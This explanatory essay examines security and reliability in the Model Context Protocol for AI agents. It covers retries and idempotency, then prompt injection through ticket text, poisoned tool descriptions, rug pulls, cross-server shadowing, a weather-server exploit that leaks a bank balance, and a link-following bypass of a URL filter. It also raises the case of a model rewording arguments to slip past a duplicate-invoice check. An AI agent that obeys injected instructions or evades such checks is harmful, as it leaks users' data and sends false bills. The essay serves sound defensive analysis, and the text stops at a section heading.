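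The three example tools cover three of the four combinations. For the fourth, suppose the user has written a script called `log_hours`, which records time worked, and runs it on a rented server to make it available from several computers. Each combination calls for different precautions:

| | Own | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | `read_file`: ordinary error handling | `search_tickets`: a fixed version, and limits on the files, keys and network addresses it can reach |
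| **Far** | `log_hours`: deadlines, safe retries and a login that keeps strangers out | `send_invoice`: deadlines, safe retries, a token with narrow permissions, and no more data than the task needs |

Much of the work on remote calls, from Birrell and Nelson's system to Service Weaver, concerned remote components that belonged to the same organization as the caller. This probably helps explain why critics of location transparency wrote much about failure but little about trust.

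With `log_hours`, the user does not have to worry that the script is malicious, but a careless retry could still record the same hours twice. The script also needs a login, because other people can reach a server on the internet. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, and about 41% of them let anyone call their tools without logging in. Most of those they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal service that exposed more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

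Distance and trust can still affect each other. By Miller and colleagues' reasoning, a user who relies on `log_hours` also relies on the rented machine, and so on the company that rents it out. A component that is both remote and run by another party poses a further difficulty. Miller and colleagues thought that cryptography could help prevent a remote party from corrupting a program's work, but that also guaranteeing progress was infeasible over the internet. If the billing company deliberately ignored a request, the host might simply get no reply, as it would if the connection had broken.

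Greater distance can also make a foreign component safer. In 2025, the cloud hosting company Fly.io recommended that people run MCP servers on a remote machine that only they can reach, using a token they can revoke. According to sysdesign-wiki's *What are MCP Servers?* (2025), which summarises the advice, that machine may hold secrets such as a GitHub token, but neither the host nor other tool servers can read them directly. The reasoning is sound, although Fly.io sells a product for this setup. If the user moved the ticket package to such a machine, calls would take longer and could fail in more ways, but the package could no longer access the rest of the laptop.

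The table classifies tools by who controls them, but this does not determine whether their results can be trusted. The user controls `read_file`, but Harlow may have written the contract it reads. The support tickets would come from outsiders even if the user had written the search program.

### Does a local tool server share the host's trust boundary?

Researchers disagree about how to describe a component that is near but foreign. Zhou and colleagues write that a server launched as a subprocess "remains within the same trust boundary as the host", whereas one that runs as a network service needs the authentication and access control of a web application. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), reports D. Traub's warning on the protocol's GitHub page that the term "server" confuses local executables with remote servers, and so gives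 people dangerous misconceptions about privileges and exposure. Someone who hears "server" may well imagine a machine elsewhere that sees only what the host sends it, and install a package without realising that it will run with their own account's permissions.

The protocol's history may explain why people trust local servers. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) says MCP was originally meant to connect Claude's desktop application to local files and simple tools. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first specification in November 2024 did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and the March 2025 revision introduced OAuth for servers on the web. OAuth addressed the risk from strangers on the network, but it does not protect against a harmful package that the user has already installed.

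Miller and colleagues' distinction between relying and trusting resolves most of the disagreement. On an ordinary laptop, nothing protects the host's files from a subprocess running under the same account, so the host relies on the subprocess completely. If sharing a trust boundary means relying in this way, Zhou and colleagues are right, and their description was adequate for a study of logins over the network. But readers could easily mistake a statement about the host's exposure for an assurance that the server is safe. The trust boundary between the package and the host still exists, but the operating system does not enforce it.

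Gaire and colleagues associate the subprocess transport with "local process isolation", a phrase that could similarly mislead readers. The isolation separates memory and contains crashes, but the subprocess can still reach the files, keys and network connections available to the user's account.

A local package can therefore be more dangerous than a remote service whose operator is equally unknown. The code of `search_tickets` starts running when the host launches it, so a malicious version could do harm even if the model never called the tool. It could copy the user's documents and other tool servers' settings. If the host kept the billing token in a file that the user's account can read, the package could take the token and send invoices itself. Fly.io gave its advice partly in response to this kind of theft between local servers. Sysdesign-wiki attributes the danger to how people install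 the servers and distinguishes it from prompt injection. The remote billing company receives only what the host sends. A dishonest employee there could misuse the billing account but could not open the contract on the laptop.

In another entry, sysdesign-wiki notes that a remote server's permissions limit the damage an injected instruction can do there, whereas a local server can use the credentials on the user's workstation. The entry calls the remote arrangement "sometimes better, sometimes worse".

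A remote component can be worse than a local untrusted one because its operator can change the code at any time. Gaire and colleagues describe "rug pulls", in which a tool behaves well until people trust it and then turns harmful. The causes they list include server code that the operator can alter and the lack of any trigger for asking users to approve the tool again. The user can stay on one version of the ticket package, keep a copy and have someone inspect it, but can do none of this with the billing company's code. These precautions protect less if the package downloads more code while it runs. The billing company could also run different code for different customers, and an inspector with one account might never notice. The user also can't take back data that the company has already received.

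Remote servers also give attackers a way in that does not involve the user's machine. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one authentication flaw, and many of the flaws could let an attacker take over accounts or obtain sensitive information. The researchers chose these from 2,428 servers that used OAuth, keeping only those they could test from start to finish, so the others may be more or less secure. By contrast, the ticket package exchanges messages only with the host that launched it and has no login for a stranger to attack.

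## What happens when a tool call is slow, lost or repeated?

Even an honest billing company can bill Harlow Ltd twice. If the connection drops just after the invoice goes out, the agent has to decide whether to repeat the call without knowing whether the company's server did the work. Waldo and colleagues described this problem for programs in which a programmer had written every call in advance. In an agent, the model chooses each call as it goes along, which eases some of the difficulties and makes others harder to fix.

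### Waiting for the model and for the network

When an agent makes n tool calls one after another, the task takes roughly

T = n × (m + r + e)

where m is the time the model needs to read the conversation and write the next call, r is the time the messages spend on the network, and e is the time the tool takes to run.

The speed of light sets a minimum for r. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of optical fibre, so a message to a server 6,000 kilometres away and the reply need at least 60 milliseconds. Detours and routers add to this, so 100 milliseconds is a reasonable round figure. Model time depends on the model, the length of the conversation and how much the model reasons before it writes the call. Suppose it is 3 seconds, and the tool runs for 50 milliseconds. A call to the distant server then takes 3.15 seconds, and the same call to a program on the laptop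 takes 3.05 seconds. The remote call takes about 1.03 times as long as the local one, whereas Waldo and colleagues wrote about remote calls that took at least ten thousand times as long.

The number of calls therefore matters much more than where they go. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) reports GitHub's measurements of its own automated workflows. One workflow only had to scan changes to local files, but in a single run the agent called a repository search tool 342 times. These calls made up 58% of all its tool calls and contributed nothing to the job. Kearns points out that each one also required a step of model reasoning. At 3 seconds a step, they would have taken 17 minutes of model time, compared with about 34 seconds on the network. Unused tools also add to what the model has to read. The 40 tools on GitHub's server added 10 to 15 kilobytes of definitions to every model request, and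 removing the unneeded ones saved 8 to 12 kilobytes without changing what the agents did.

Some hosts let a model write a short program that calls tools, and then run the program without returning to the model after each call. Suppose the user wants to look up 200 customers in the ticket system, and the model needs 10 seconds to write a program that loops over them. With the other figures unchanged, the times are:

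| | Tool on a distant server | Tool on the laptop | Network's share of the remote total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes each of the 200 calls | 630 seconds | 610 seconds | 3% |
| The model writes one program that makes 200 calls | 40 seconds | 20 seconds | 50% |

The program is almost sixteen times as fast, but the network now accounts for half the time, so moving the tool to the laptop would halve the total. The long-standing remedy for latency is an interface that needs fewer messages. A version of `search_tickets` that accepted a list of customers would bring the remote total down to about 20 seconds. The program could instead send many calls at once, but the Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit how often clients call their tools, so some of the calls might fail.

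### When the reply does not arrive

The 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed a client's ability to resume a response stream after a connection breaks. When a client sends a tool call over the web, the server replies with either a single message or a stream that carries progress reports and then the result. Under previous revisions, if the stream broke, the client could reconnect, name the last event it had received and collect what it had missed, provided the server supported this. Now, according to MCP's list of changes, "A broken response stream loses the in-flight request", and the client must send it again as a new request with a new ID.

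The revision also removes sessions, which had let a server connect one request with the next. A busy service usually runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. With sessions, either the load balancer had to send each client back to the same copy, or all the copies had to share session data. Now every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy can answer it. The project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents this as the revision's main change.

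A copy of the server can now crash without ending any sessions, but a client can no longer recover a lost reply by reconnecting. This may matter little in practice. Alexander (2026), whose proposal *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* removed sessions, observed that almost no clients resumed a session after a disconnection or restart. MCP's TypeScript library did not offer a public way to rebuild a session on another machine.

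Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation. The server should stop work as soon as practical and must send nothing more about that request. A laptop losing its wireless signal may therefore have the same effect on the server as a user pressing "stop". When the connection to the billing company breaks, the company may not have started on the invoice, may have recorded it without emailing it, or may have finished.

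If the client then tries again, the billing company receives two messages. Without the version and capability details, they look like this:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "send_invoice",
    "arguments": { "customer": "Harlow Ltd", "amount_eur": 1200 } } }

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "send_invoice",
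    "arguments": { "customer": "Harlow Ltd", "amount_eur": 1200 } } }
```

The two messages differ only in their IDs, which don't show whether the second is a retry or Harlow owes the same amount for another month. As Alexander explains, the ID lets the sender match a response to a request, and it only has to differ from the IDs of requests still awaiting a response. Two identical records in Waldo's queue created the same ambiguity.

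### A thousand invoices

Suppose the billing server always receives the request and acts on it, but the reply gets lost with probability p, independently each time. If the client retries until it receives a reply, the server acts once for certain, a second time with probability p, a third time with probability p², and so on. The expected number of invoices for each one intended is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

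If each reply has a probability p = 0.01 of being lost, the system sends each invoice about 1.0101 times on average, so a batch of 1,000 invoices produces roughly ten duplicates. If each is for €1,200, customers receive about €12,000 in false bills. Allowing only one retry hardly helps, because the first retries alone produce ten duplicates on average. Failures also tend to cluster. During an outage in which half the replies get lost, unlimited retries send each invoice twice on average.

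Never retrying is safe only if every request reaches the server. Suppose a further 1% of requests are lost before they get there. The client then gets no reply for about 20 of its 1,000 invoices. About ten of those customers have received an invoice and about ten have not, but the client cannot tell which. Retrying all 20 would bill the first group twice, and retrying none would leave the second group without a bill.

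### Keys that identify a retry

Waldo and colleagues' remedy for the queue was a request identifier, which developers now usually call an idempotency key. Slides by Munjal for a 2026 conference of MCP developers apply it to a tool that refunds payments. The caller creates the key before the first attempt and reuses it on every retry. The server saves the result under the key. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the saved result without making another refund.

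Munjal's slides add that the server should commit the effect and the key in one transaction. If the billing server sent an invoice and crashed before saving the key, the retry would send a second one. If it saved the key first and then crashed, the retry would report success for an invoice that was never sent. Sending an email cannot be part of a database transaction, so the server instead uses the transaction to record in a table, called an outbox, that an email is due. A separate process then sends it. That process could still send a duplicate if it crashes after sending the email but before recording that it did. The key makes duplicates much rarer, but the sending step still needs its own protection against them.

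Munjal also advises setting a value instead of changing it by an amount. Repeating `set_quantity(7)` leaves the quantity at 7, but repeating "add one" adds another item each time. This advice has the same limit that Waldo and colleagues found with their directory. If someone else changes the quantity to 9 before the retry arrives, the retry changes it back to 7.

MCP has no standard field for an idempotency key. Its nearest equivalent is `idempotentHint`, a tool annotation that a server can use to mark a tool as idempotent. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* warns that all annotations are only hints and that clients should not base decisions on annotations from untrusted servers. Even an accurate hint only indicates to the host whether retrying is safe. The correct value for `send_invoice` is false. If the billing company added a key to the tool's arguments and enforced it,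 the value could become true, because a retry would then carry the same key.

The developer of each tool has to make repeated calls safe. AWS's *MCP went stateless* advises companies that run MCP servers on Amazon's cloud to make their tools idempotent, because clients now resend interrupted calls. But MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, as the US National Security Agency notes in its May 2026 guidance, so a host that connects to hundreds of servers cannot rely on all of them having followed the advice.

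In March 2026, MarlzRana's pull request 2338, *wip* (2026), proposed a standard key for MCP's official Python library. It added a field called `idempotencyKey` to the tool call and a setting for the number of retries after a time-out. In the example code in *MCP Idempotency Demo*, the library generates a random key for each tool call and sends the same key again when it retries after a time-out, so the developer doesn't have to manage keys. The tool's code can read the key to recognise the retry.

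A reviewer closed the pull request on the day it opened because the library could not include a field that the specification lacked. The project had earlier deferred idempotency keys to a future proposal and assigned them to its transports working group, but nobody had filed that proposal. MarlzRana replied that the code was only a demonstration for a discussion within MCP's financial services group. The July revision's list of changes does not mention idempotency keys.

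Even if the project adopted this design, it would cover only the library's own retries. If the library gives up and reports a time-out, the model may call `send_invoice` again. The library would treat this as a new call and generate a new key, and the billing company would send another invoice. Birrell and Nelson's call identifiers had the same limitation. To prevent the duplicate, the host would have to recognise the model's second call as a repeat, or the model would have to send the first call's key again with the second.

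### Long jobs

Some tools take minutes or hours, and a connection is more likely to break the longer it stays open. MCP's optional Tasks extension lets a server answer a tool call immediately with a task ID and do the work afterwards. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension* specifies that the client then checks on the task with a separate request, `tasks/get`. This request only reads the task's status, so the client can repeat it any number of times. The server must store the task durably before sending the ID, and clients should save the ID so that they can resume checking after a crash.

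A client that never receives the first reply still cannot ask about its task, because the server generates the task ID and sends it in that reply. TinyFish's *MCP's new Tasks primitive formalizes the handoff problem* objected that, in an earlier version of the design, a client that lost the first reply could not retry without risking a duplicate. The redesigned extension still has the server generate the ID, and it drops the earlier request for listing tasks, so a client can no longer search for the task it lost. The request was dropped because, without sessions, a server may be unable to tell which tasks belong to which caller. The extension still reduces the risk for long jobs, because the connection has to last only until the server has created the task, which may take a fraction of a second instead of an hour.

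Cancelling a task also leaves its outcome uncertain, because the server must acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the task. An agent that cancels a task that sends an invoice and immediately issues a corrected one could end up sending both. To be safe, the agent would have to keep checking the first task until it reached a final status, although the extension allows clients to stop tracking a task once they have asked to cancel it.

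### Questions in the middle of a call

A server sometimes needs an answer from the user before it can finish; for example, the billing company might want the user to confirm the amount. Before July 2026, the server could send this question while the original call stayed open. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the call by returning the question, usually with a string called `requestState` that records its progress. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again under a new ID, with the answer and an exact copy of any `requestState` it received.

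Retries are thus part of normal operation, and tools have to allow for them. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, points out that the code handling the call starts again from the top on each retry. If the billing server records an invoice and then asks for confirmation, it could record a second invoice when the answer arrives, unless its author has planned for this. The protocol doesn't limit how many times a server can ask for more input, so Körbächer recommends counting the rounds and giving up after a reasonable number.

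The string passes through the client, which could alter it or use it twice. In Körbächer's example, a server asks whether to delete three files, and a malicious client edits the string so that the server skips the confirmation and deletes a different file. The specification requires servers to protect the string with a cryptographic check if the string affects what the server does. It also recommends an expiry time and a record of the user and request the string belongs to. These measures restrict reuse but do not guarantee that a string works only once. A server that needs this guarantee has to keep its own record of the strings it has accepted.

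Such a record could also prevent duplicate invoices. The specification lets a server return the string without any question, and the client may then retry immediately. The billing server could answer every first request with a string containing a fresh identifier, and send the invoice only when the client returned that string. If the first reply got lost, no invoice would have gone out. If the second got lost, the client could repeat the request with the same string, and the server would recognise the identifier and not send another invoice. This would add a round trip to each invoice, and it would work only if the client kept the string after a broken connection. If the model started again with a new call, it would get a new identifier, and the server could still send a duplicate.

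### State that the model carries

Removing sessions also meant that servers needed another way to keep state between calls. Previously, a shopping server could keep one cart per session, so a tool for adding an item took only the item's name. This worked poorly because the specification did not define how long a session lasted. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for each tool call, and that Claude's website did the same until recently. Many desktop applications kept one session from launch until the user quit. A cart could therefore vanish before the next call or be shared among unrelated conversations.

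An identifier called a handle replaces the session. A tool named `create_basket` returns something like `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it as an argument whenever it adds an item or checks out. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text. The model decides which agents share which resources, which a session could not allow. In Alexander's example, several agents research products for one order, so they need a common cart but separate web browsers. The coordinating agent can give them all the same cart handle while each creates its own browser.

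Few servers needed this change. A survey that used a language model to classify the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers found that 90% did not refer to session IDs and only 2.5% used them to store application data. The survey did not cover private servers, which may differ.

Handles expose some state that transport code used to hide, and the model becomes responsible for it. Alexander warns that the model may reproduce a handle slightly wrong, or the host may drop it when shortening a long conversation to fit the model's context. Alexander thinks current models carry such identifiers reliably, because they already do this with file paths and web addresses, but the proposal includes no measurements. A server can help the model recover from a lost or wrong handle by providing a tool that lists existing carts. It should also put the expiry rule in the tool's description, where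 the model will read it.

In Model Context Protocol, a handle is "a name, not a capability" on servers that require a login. A capability in Hardy's sense would also carry permission to use the cart. A handle should not, because handles end up in chat logs and in the instructions one agent gives another. Alexander compares handles to the IDs in Google Docs addresses, which many people may see but which don't by themselves open a private document. The server must therefore check on every call that this user may use this cart. Kearns warns that a server that skips this check could become a confused deputy.

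A server without logins can check only the handle, so there the handle does act as a capability, and anyone who obtains it can use the cart. Alexander advises generating such handles from at least 128 random bits, which makes them infeasible to guess, and letting them expire.

Handles can also make retries safer if a tool's designer divides the work suitably. The billing company could replace `send_invoice` with one tool that creates a draft and returns its handle, and another that sends the draft. If the reply to the first call got lost, the agent would create a second draft, and the first would sit unused. If the reply to the second call got lost, the agent could send the same draft again, and the server would detect that it had already gone out. Because the handle is in the conversation, even a retry that the model writes itself would be safe, provided it reuses the existing draft. Waldo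 and colleagues recommended this kind of interface change.

### Forty years of practice

Julien Simon made the best-known version of the charge that MCP's designers ignored the history of RPC. Simon, in *Why MCP's Disregard for 40 Years of RPC Best Practices Will Burn Enterprises*, compared the June 2025 revision with a series of older systems and concluded that companies were adopting a protocol that lacked features every production RPC system since 1982 had considered essential. The July 2026 revision has since dealt with some of the complaints:

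| Missing in 2025, according to Simon | Position after the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| A way to trace one request through several services | The specification documents standard fields for this |
| Instructions for caching | Lists of tools and data that the server offers for reading carry expiry times; results of tool calls do not |
| Servers that can scale without tying a client to one machine | The revision removes sessions |
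| Deadlines that pass from one service to the next | The list of changes includes none |
| Standard rules for safe retries | The list of changes includes none |

Passing on a deadline means that each service sends the next one the time remaining, so that none works on a result nobody is waiting for. Simon warned that without this a single slow tool could block a whole agent. A host can set its own time limit and close the stream to signal that it has stopped waiting. But the server learns of the limit only after time has run out, so it cannot decline at the start a job that would take too long.

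For errors, the revision mainly reserves a range of code numbers. The new codes in that range cover mismatched headers, missing client capabilities and unsupported protocol versions, but none indicates whether a tool has done its work. AWS's claim that the revision provides standard error codes clients can use to decide whether to retry therefore seems overstated.

Simon overstated parts of the case. The essay begins its history with the Unix RPC system of 1982, but that family of software, which Oracle's guide covers, left safe retries to programmers much as MCP does. Simon praises gRPC for passing on deadlines, but gRPC sets no deadline unless the developer does. Simon also wrote that MCP offers no reliable way to match requests with responses, although JSON-RPC's IDs do this. The essay draws on Simon's experience with earlier protocols and gives no count of failures in companies that use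 MCP. Its complaint about retries still holds, and matters more now that clients have to resend broken calls.

### Can a model work it out from the error message?

A defender of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could reply that older protocols needed precise rules because the programs that used them could not interpret error messages written in ordinary language. A conventional program can respond only to errors its programmer anticipated. In an example from the MCP specification, a travel tool rejects a booking. The error message says that the departure date must be in the future and gives today's date. A model can read this and choose another date, even if nobody wrote code for the case. The specification therefore advises hosts to pass tool errors to the model.

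This is an advantage over the programs that corrupted their files on soft-mounted disks. A model can also use other tools to investigate. If the billing company offered a tool for listing invoices, a capable model could check for Harlow's before sending another.

The reply fails when the model has no informative message to read. If the connection breaks, the host can report only that the call timed out, which doesn't show whether the invoice was sent. Checking the list of invoices helps, but the billing company may still be processing the first request, so an invoice missing from the list could appear a minute later. The agent in the running example has no tool for listing invoices and would have to ask the user.

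Even when the server returns an error, the action may have happened. If the billing company's server relies on another firm's email service and gets no reply from it, the server would report a failed connection, although the email may have gone out. The specification groups such failures with invalid dates, as errors after which a model can "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". Retrying makes sense when the error was a date in the past, but here it could produce a duplicate. Adjusting the parameters could also defeat a safeguard. If the billing company rejected a second identical invoice within the hour, a model that changed "Harlow Ltd" to "Harlow Limited" on its second attempt would get past the check.

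The specification gives no figures for how often models recover from errors. To test the difficult case, an experimenter would have to let the server act, suppress its reply and then count the invoices. An experiment that returned clear error messages would test only the case where the model has the most information.

When the model writes a program that sends 200 invoices, it does not read any messages while the program runs, so it must decide beforehand what the program will do if a call times out. If the program simply retries each call until it succeeds, and 1% of replies get lost after the server has acted, about two customers will receive a duplicate, but the program will report that it sent all 200 invoices successfully.

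## What can a tool server do to the agent that calls it?

A model can recover from an error because it reads the server's message and decides what to do next. It reads all other text from a tool server in the same way, so that text can also change what the model does, even when there is no error.

### Values and text

In a conventional program, a remote procedure returns a value, and the programmer has already decided what the program will do with it. Suppose the contract with Harlow sets a rate of €100 an hour, and last month's tickets record 12 hours of work. A programmer could automate the bill like this:

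```python
tickets = search_tickets("Harlow Ltd")
hours = sum(t["hours"] for t in tickets)
send_invoice("Harlow Ltd", hours * 100)
```

A conventional program also relies on the data it receives. If the ticket server wrongly reports 24 hours, the program bills Harlow twice the right amount. But the server can influence only the number the programmer chose to use. Each ticket also contains a message from whoever filed it. The program never reads these messages, so nothing in them can change the rate, the customer or the number of invoices.

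An agent doing the same job reads everything. Suppose someone at Harlow has added a remark to a ticket, addressed to any software that processes it, claiming that the two companies have agreed to halve the rate. The agent finds the rate of €100 with `read_file` and then calls `search_tickets`. The host puts the tickets into the model's context, including the remark. If the model accepts it, the model writes this call:

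```json
{ "name": "send_invoice",
  "arguments": { "customer": "Harlow Ltd", "amount_eur": 600 } }
```

The arguments match the schema, the token is valid and the customer is correct, so neither the host nor the billing company has reason to reject the call. Text from `search_tickets` has changed what `send_invoice` does, although both tools worked as their developers intended.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar weakness in older software. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes part of that text. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, but models offer no equally reliable separation. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" before the model reads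 it.

### Tool descriptions

The model reads the tool definitions before it writes anything, so a server can influence it without receiving a call. If the author of the ticket package added a false rule about calculating invoices to the description of `search_tickets`, the model might apply the rule even when the user had supplied the hours and the agent did not need to search the tickets. The log of tool calls would then contain no calls to the ticket server. Claude Code reduces this influence by withholding MCP definitions until the model searches for them, so a description has no effect until a search finds the tool.

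Security researchers call this tool poisoning. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent laboratory, says that the model takes a description as trusted context and that such attacks have "no analogue in traditional software". False documentation is a fairly close analogue, since a programmer who believes it may write a harmful program. But the programmer reads the documentation before the program runs and can test the code or ask a colleague, while the model reads the description again in every conversation and may act on it within seconds.

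The software between a tool server and the model offers little protection. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several frameworks for building agents and reports that every one forwards the fields of a tool definition to the model without validating them.

*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers ran each case five times per model in an isolated environment and used a script to check whether the harmful action had happened. Attacks that aimed to run a command on the machine succeeded in 98% of runs with GPT-4o and 96% with Claude 4 Sonnet, but only 15% with Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model. In this category, every model also completed the user's own request at least 97% of the time, so a user who judged the agent by its answer would not have noticed the attack. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these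 rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

### Results and error messages

An attacker has to control the server or the package to poison a tool's description. Many more people can poison its results, because most tools exist to fetch text that somebody else wrote. Even an uncompromised ticket server passes on whatever customers typed, and an email tool passes on whatever strangers sent.

The Model Context Protocol's tools specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs. This works for some attacks, such as code hidden in a web page, where a filter can remove particular characters, but an instruction in ordinary prose has no such characters. Many legitimate support tickets also contain instructions, because customers write to ask for things, so a filter that removed every request would make a ticket search useless.

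Error messages also reach the model in results, so a malicious server could reject a valid call and recommend a harmful fix. The model has a particular reason to follow this recommendation, because the advice in error messages usually solves the problem.

### Definitions that change after approval

A user who inspects a tool before approving it sees only the current version. Invariant Labs, a security company that described several of these attacks in 2025, pointed out that a server can change a tool's description after the client has approved it. The "rug pulls" that Gaire and colleagues describe include changes to a server's code. Changing only the description can be just as harmful, because the description influences the model directly.

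The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server's list of tools change over time so that services can add and improve tools. A server that supports change notices should send one to each client that has subscribed to them. The list also carries an expiry time, five minutes in the specification's example, which signals when to fetch a fresh copy. A host that follows these rules keeps its definitions up to date, so it also picks up a poisoned description promptly. In its May 2026 guidance, the US National Security Agency warned that a server the user trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval, and that users often do not learn of the change.

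The July 2026 revision prohibits a server from varying its list of tools between connections or as a side effect of other requests, though the server may still show different tools to callers with different permissions. The rule helps clients store the list safely, but a malicious server can break it, and the host would have trouble telling the change from an ordinary update.

In Birrell and Nelson's system, programmers generated stubs from a list of procedures before the program ran. A server could later return a wrong answer, but it could not rewrite the part of the program that decided when to call it. A tool server can do something close to that through its tool description.

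### Calls to other servers

MCP keeps servers separate, but their text enters the same model context, where a description or result from one server can affect a call to another. Invariant Labs used the term "shadowing" for one form of this, in which a malicious server's tool description changes how the agent uses a trusted server's tools.

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) showed that such an attack requires little skill. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to Anthropic's example weather server. The new code included a tool that sent data to a free website for collecting web requests, and a prompt template, which is a ready-made set of instructions that an MCP server can offer for the user to select. The template told the agent to look up the user's bank balance, supposedly to tailor its weather advice to the user's budget, and then to send the balance off on the pretext of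 improving the service.

One of the researchers had also connected Claude's desktop application to a server for their own account at Monzo, a British bank. When they selected the weather template, the agent found and called the bank's balance tool, then passed the result to the weather server's new tool. The collecting website received a balance of £1,469.36, the user's location and the time. The weather server never contacted the bank's server. Preparing the attack took less than two hours and cost nothing.

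The application asked for approval before each call, and the researcher, playing the victim, gave it. Croce and South assumed that ordinary users would do the same because the requests seemed to fit the task. They reported one successful demonstration and no success rate. The attack required the victim to have installed both servers and to have a valid login at the bank. The weather server also ran on the user's own computer, where, like the ticket package, it might have been able to steal a token directly, so the route through the model matters more for a remote server.

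### Requests to the host's model

MCP also lets a server request that the host run its model on text the server has written, which the protocol calls sampling. For example, the developer of a ticket server can use it to summarise long tickets without paying for access to a model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers now send these requests the same way as questions to the user, and the client attaches the model's output when it repeats the call.

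Sampling requests give a server considerable influence over what the model reads. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) lets the server write messages with the role "user", suggest a system prompt, and define tools for the model to use during the exchange. The server may also ask the host to include context from every connected server, although that option is now deprecated. The host can change or ignore the system prompt and the request for context. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a sampling request.

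The danger of a server's request to use the model depends on how the host handles it. If the host runs the request as a separate conversation containing only the server's messages, the server gains little beyond free use of a model. If the host adds the user's conversation or results from other tools, the model's answer may reveal private information to the server. If the host adds the request to the main conversation, the server's text appears there as though the user had written it.

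The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, but it remains in the specification for at least twelve months. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) gave low adoption and complexity as the main reasons. Few clients supported the feature, and servers could use a model provider directly. Van Gent also listed less exposure to prompt injection and data theft as a benefit. Because of the low adoption, sampling probably endangered fewer users than the other four channels. In the Model Context Protocol project's Python library, old server code that initiates a sampling request fails under the new revision because the connection has no channel for such requests.

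### Why the combination matters

None of the tools in the running example is especially dangerous alone, but a combination of such tools can still let an attacker steal data. An agent is at risk if it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. The attacker can then use that text to tell the agent to find the data and send it.

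The billing agent has all three. It can read contracts with `read_file`, it receives strangers' text through `search_tickets`, and it can contact customers with `send_invoice`. An attacker could use `send_invoice` to steal information even though it accepts only a customer's name and an amount. Suppose Northgate is also a customer and wants to know what Harlow pays. A ticket from Northgate could lead the agent to read Harlow's contract and send Northgate an invoice for exactly one hour at Harlow's rate. If the invoice were for €100, Northgate would know that Harlow pays €100 an hour. Removing any one of the three tools would prevent this.

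Willison argued that MCP increases the danger because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. When researchers find such a leak in a finished product, the vendor can usually block the route by which data escapes, but no vendor can do this for a combination that a user assembled. The protocol's maintainers agreed in a March 2026 post on tool annotations, writing that "the risk profile is a property of the session, not of any single server" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They added that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or was part of the host.

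If an agent is connected to n servers, there are n × (n − 1) routes by which one server could influence another, so two servers have 2 routes and five have 20. Croce and South wrote that each new server expands the attack surface exponentially, which overstates the growth in these routes, but their number still grows fast enough to make a thorough review impractical for someone with dozens of servers.

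The trifecta concerns data theft and does not cover every harmful action. Harlow's half-price invoice required only a customer's text and a tool that could act on it, with no theft of private information. An agent with `search_tickets` and `send_invoice` but no access to private files would pass Willison's test and could still send false bills.

### Demonstrations and actual harm

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these attacks work on widely used products. In a 2025 demonstration that the National Security Agency describes, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's descriptions changed how the agent used the WhatsApp server and led it to expose the user's messages. To avoid suspicion, the malicious server offered a harmless description for approval at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second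 use.

A second demonstration in 2025 needed no malicious server. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone may file, read the user's private code repositories, and publish changes. An attacker could put instructions in a public issue to make the agent copy private material into a public place. Willison cited it as an example of one server supplying the whole trifecta. The National Security Agency partly blamed permissions, because users gave the server access to all their repositories when a task might have needed only one.

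The third case, from July 2026, involved the web-fetching tool in Claude's chat service rather than MCP. Anthropic had restricted which addresses the tool could visit, to prevent attackers from making it send out private data in a web address. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* recounts how the researcher Ayush Paul got around this. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got the agent to spell out the user's details by following one link after another. Paul could then read the user's name, home city and employer from the site's log. Anthropic later stopped the tool from following such links.

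These were all demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from unwilling victims. The National Security Agency lists the WhatsApp and GitHub cases under "real-world" security issues, but that heading covers risks "identified and/or exploited", and the agency doesn't name a victim or give the size of a loss for any of its examples. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". As of August 2026 he still expected a major disaster involving coding agents, though he hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year. The lack of reported thefts is only modestly reassuring, because victims may not notice that an agent leaked their data if it also finished the user's task.

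### Does the protocol itself make attacks easier?

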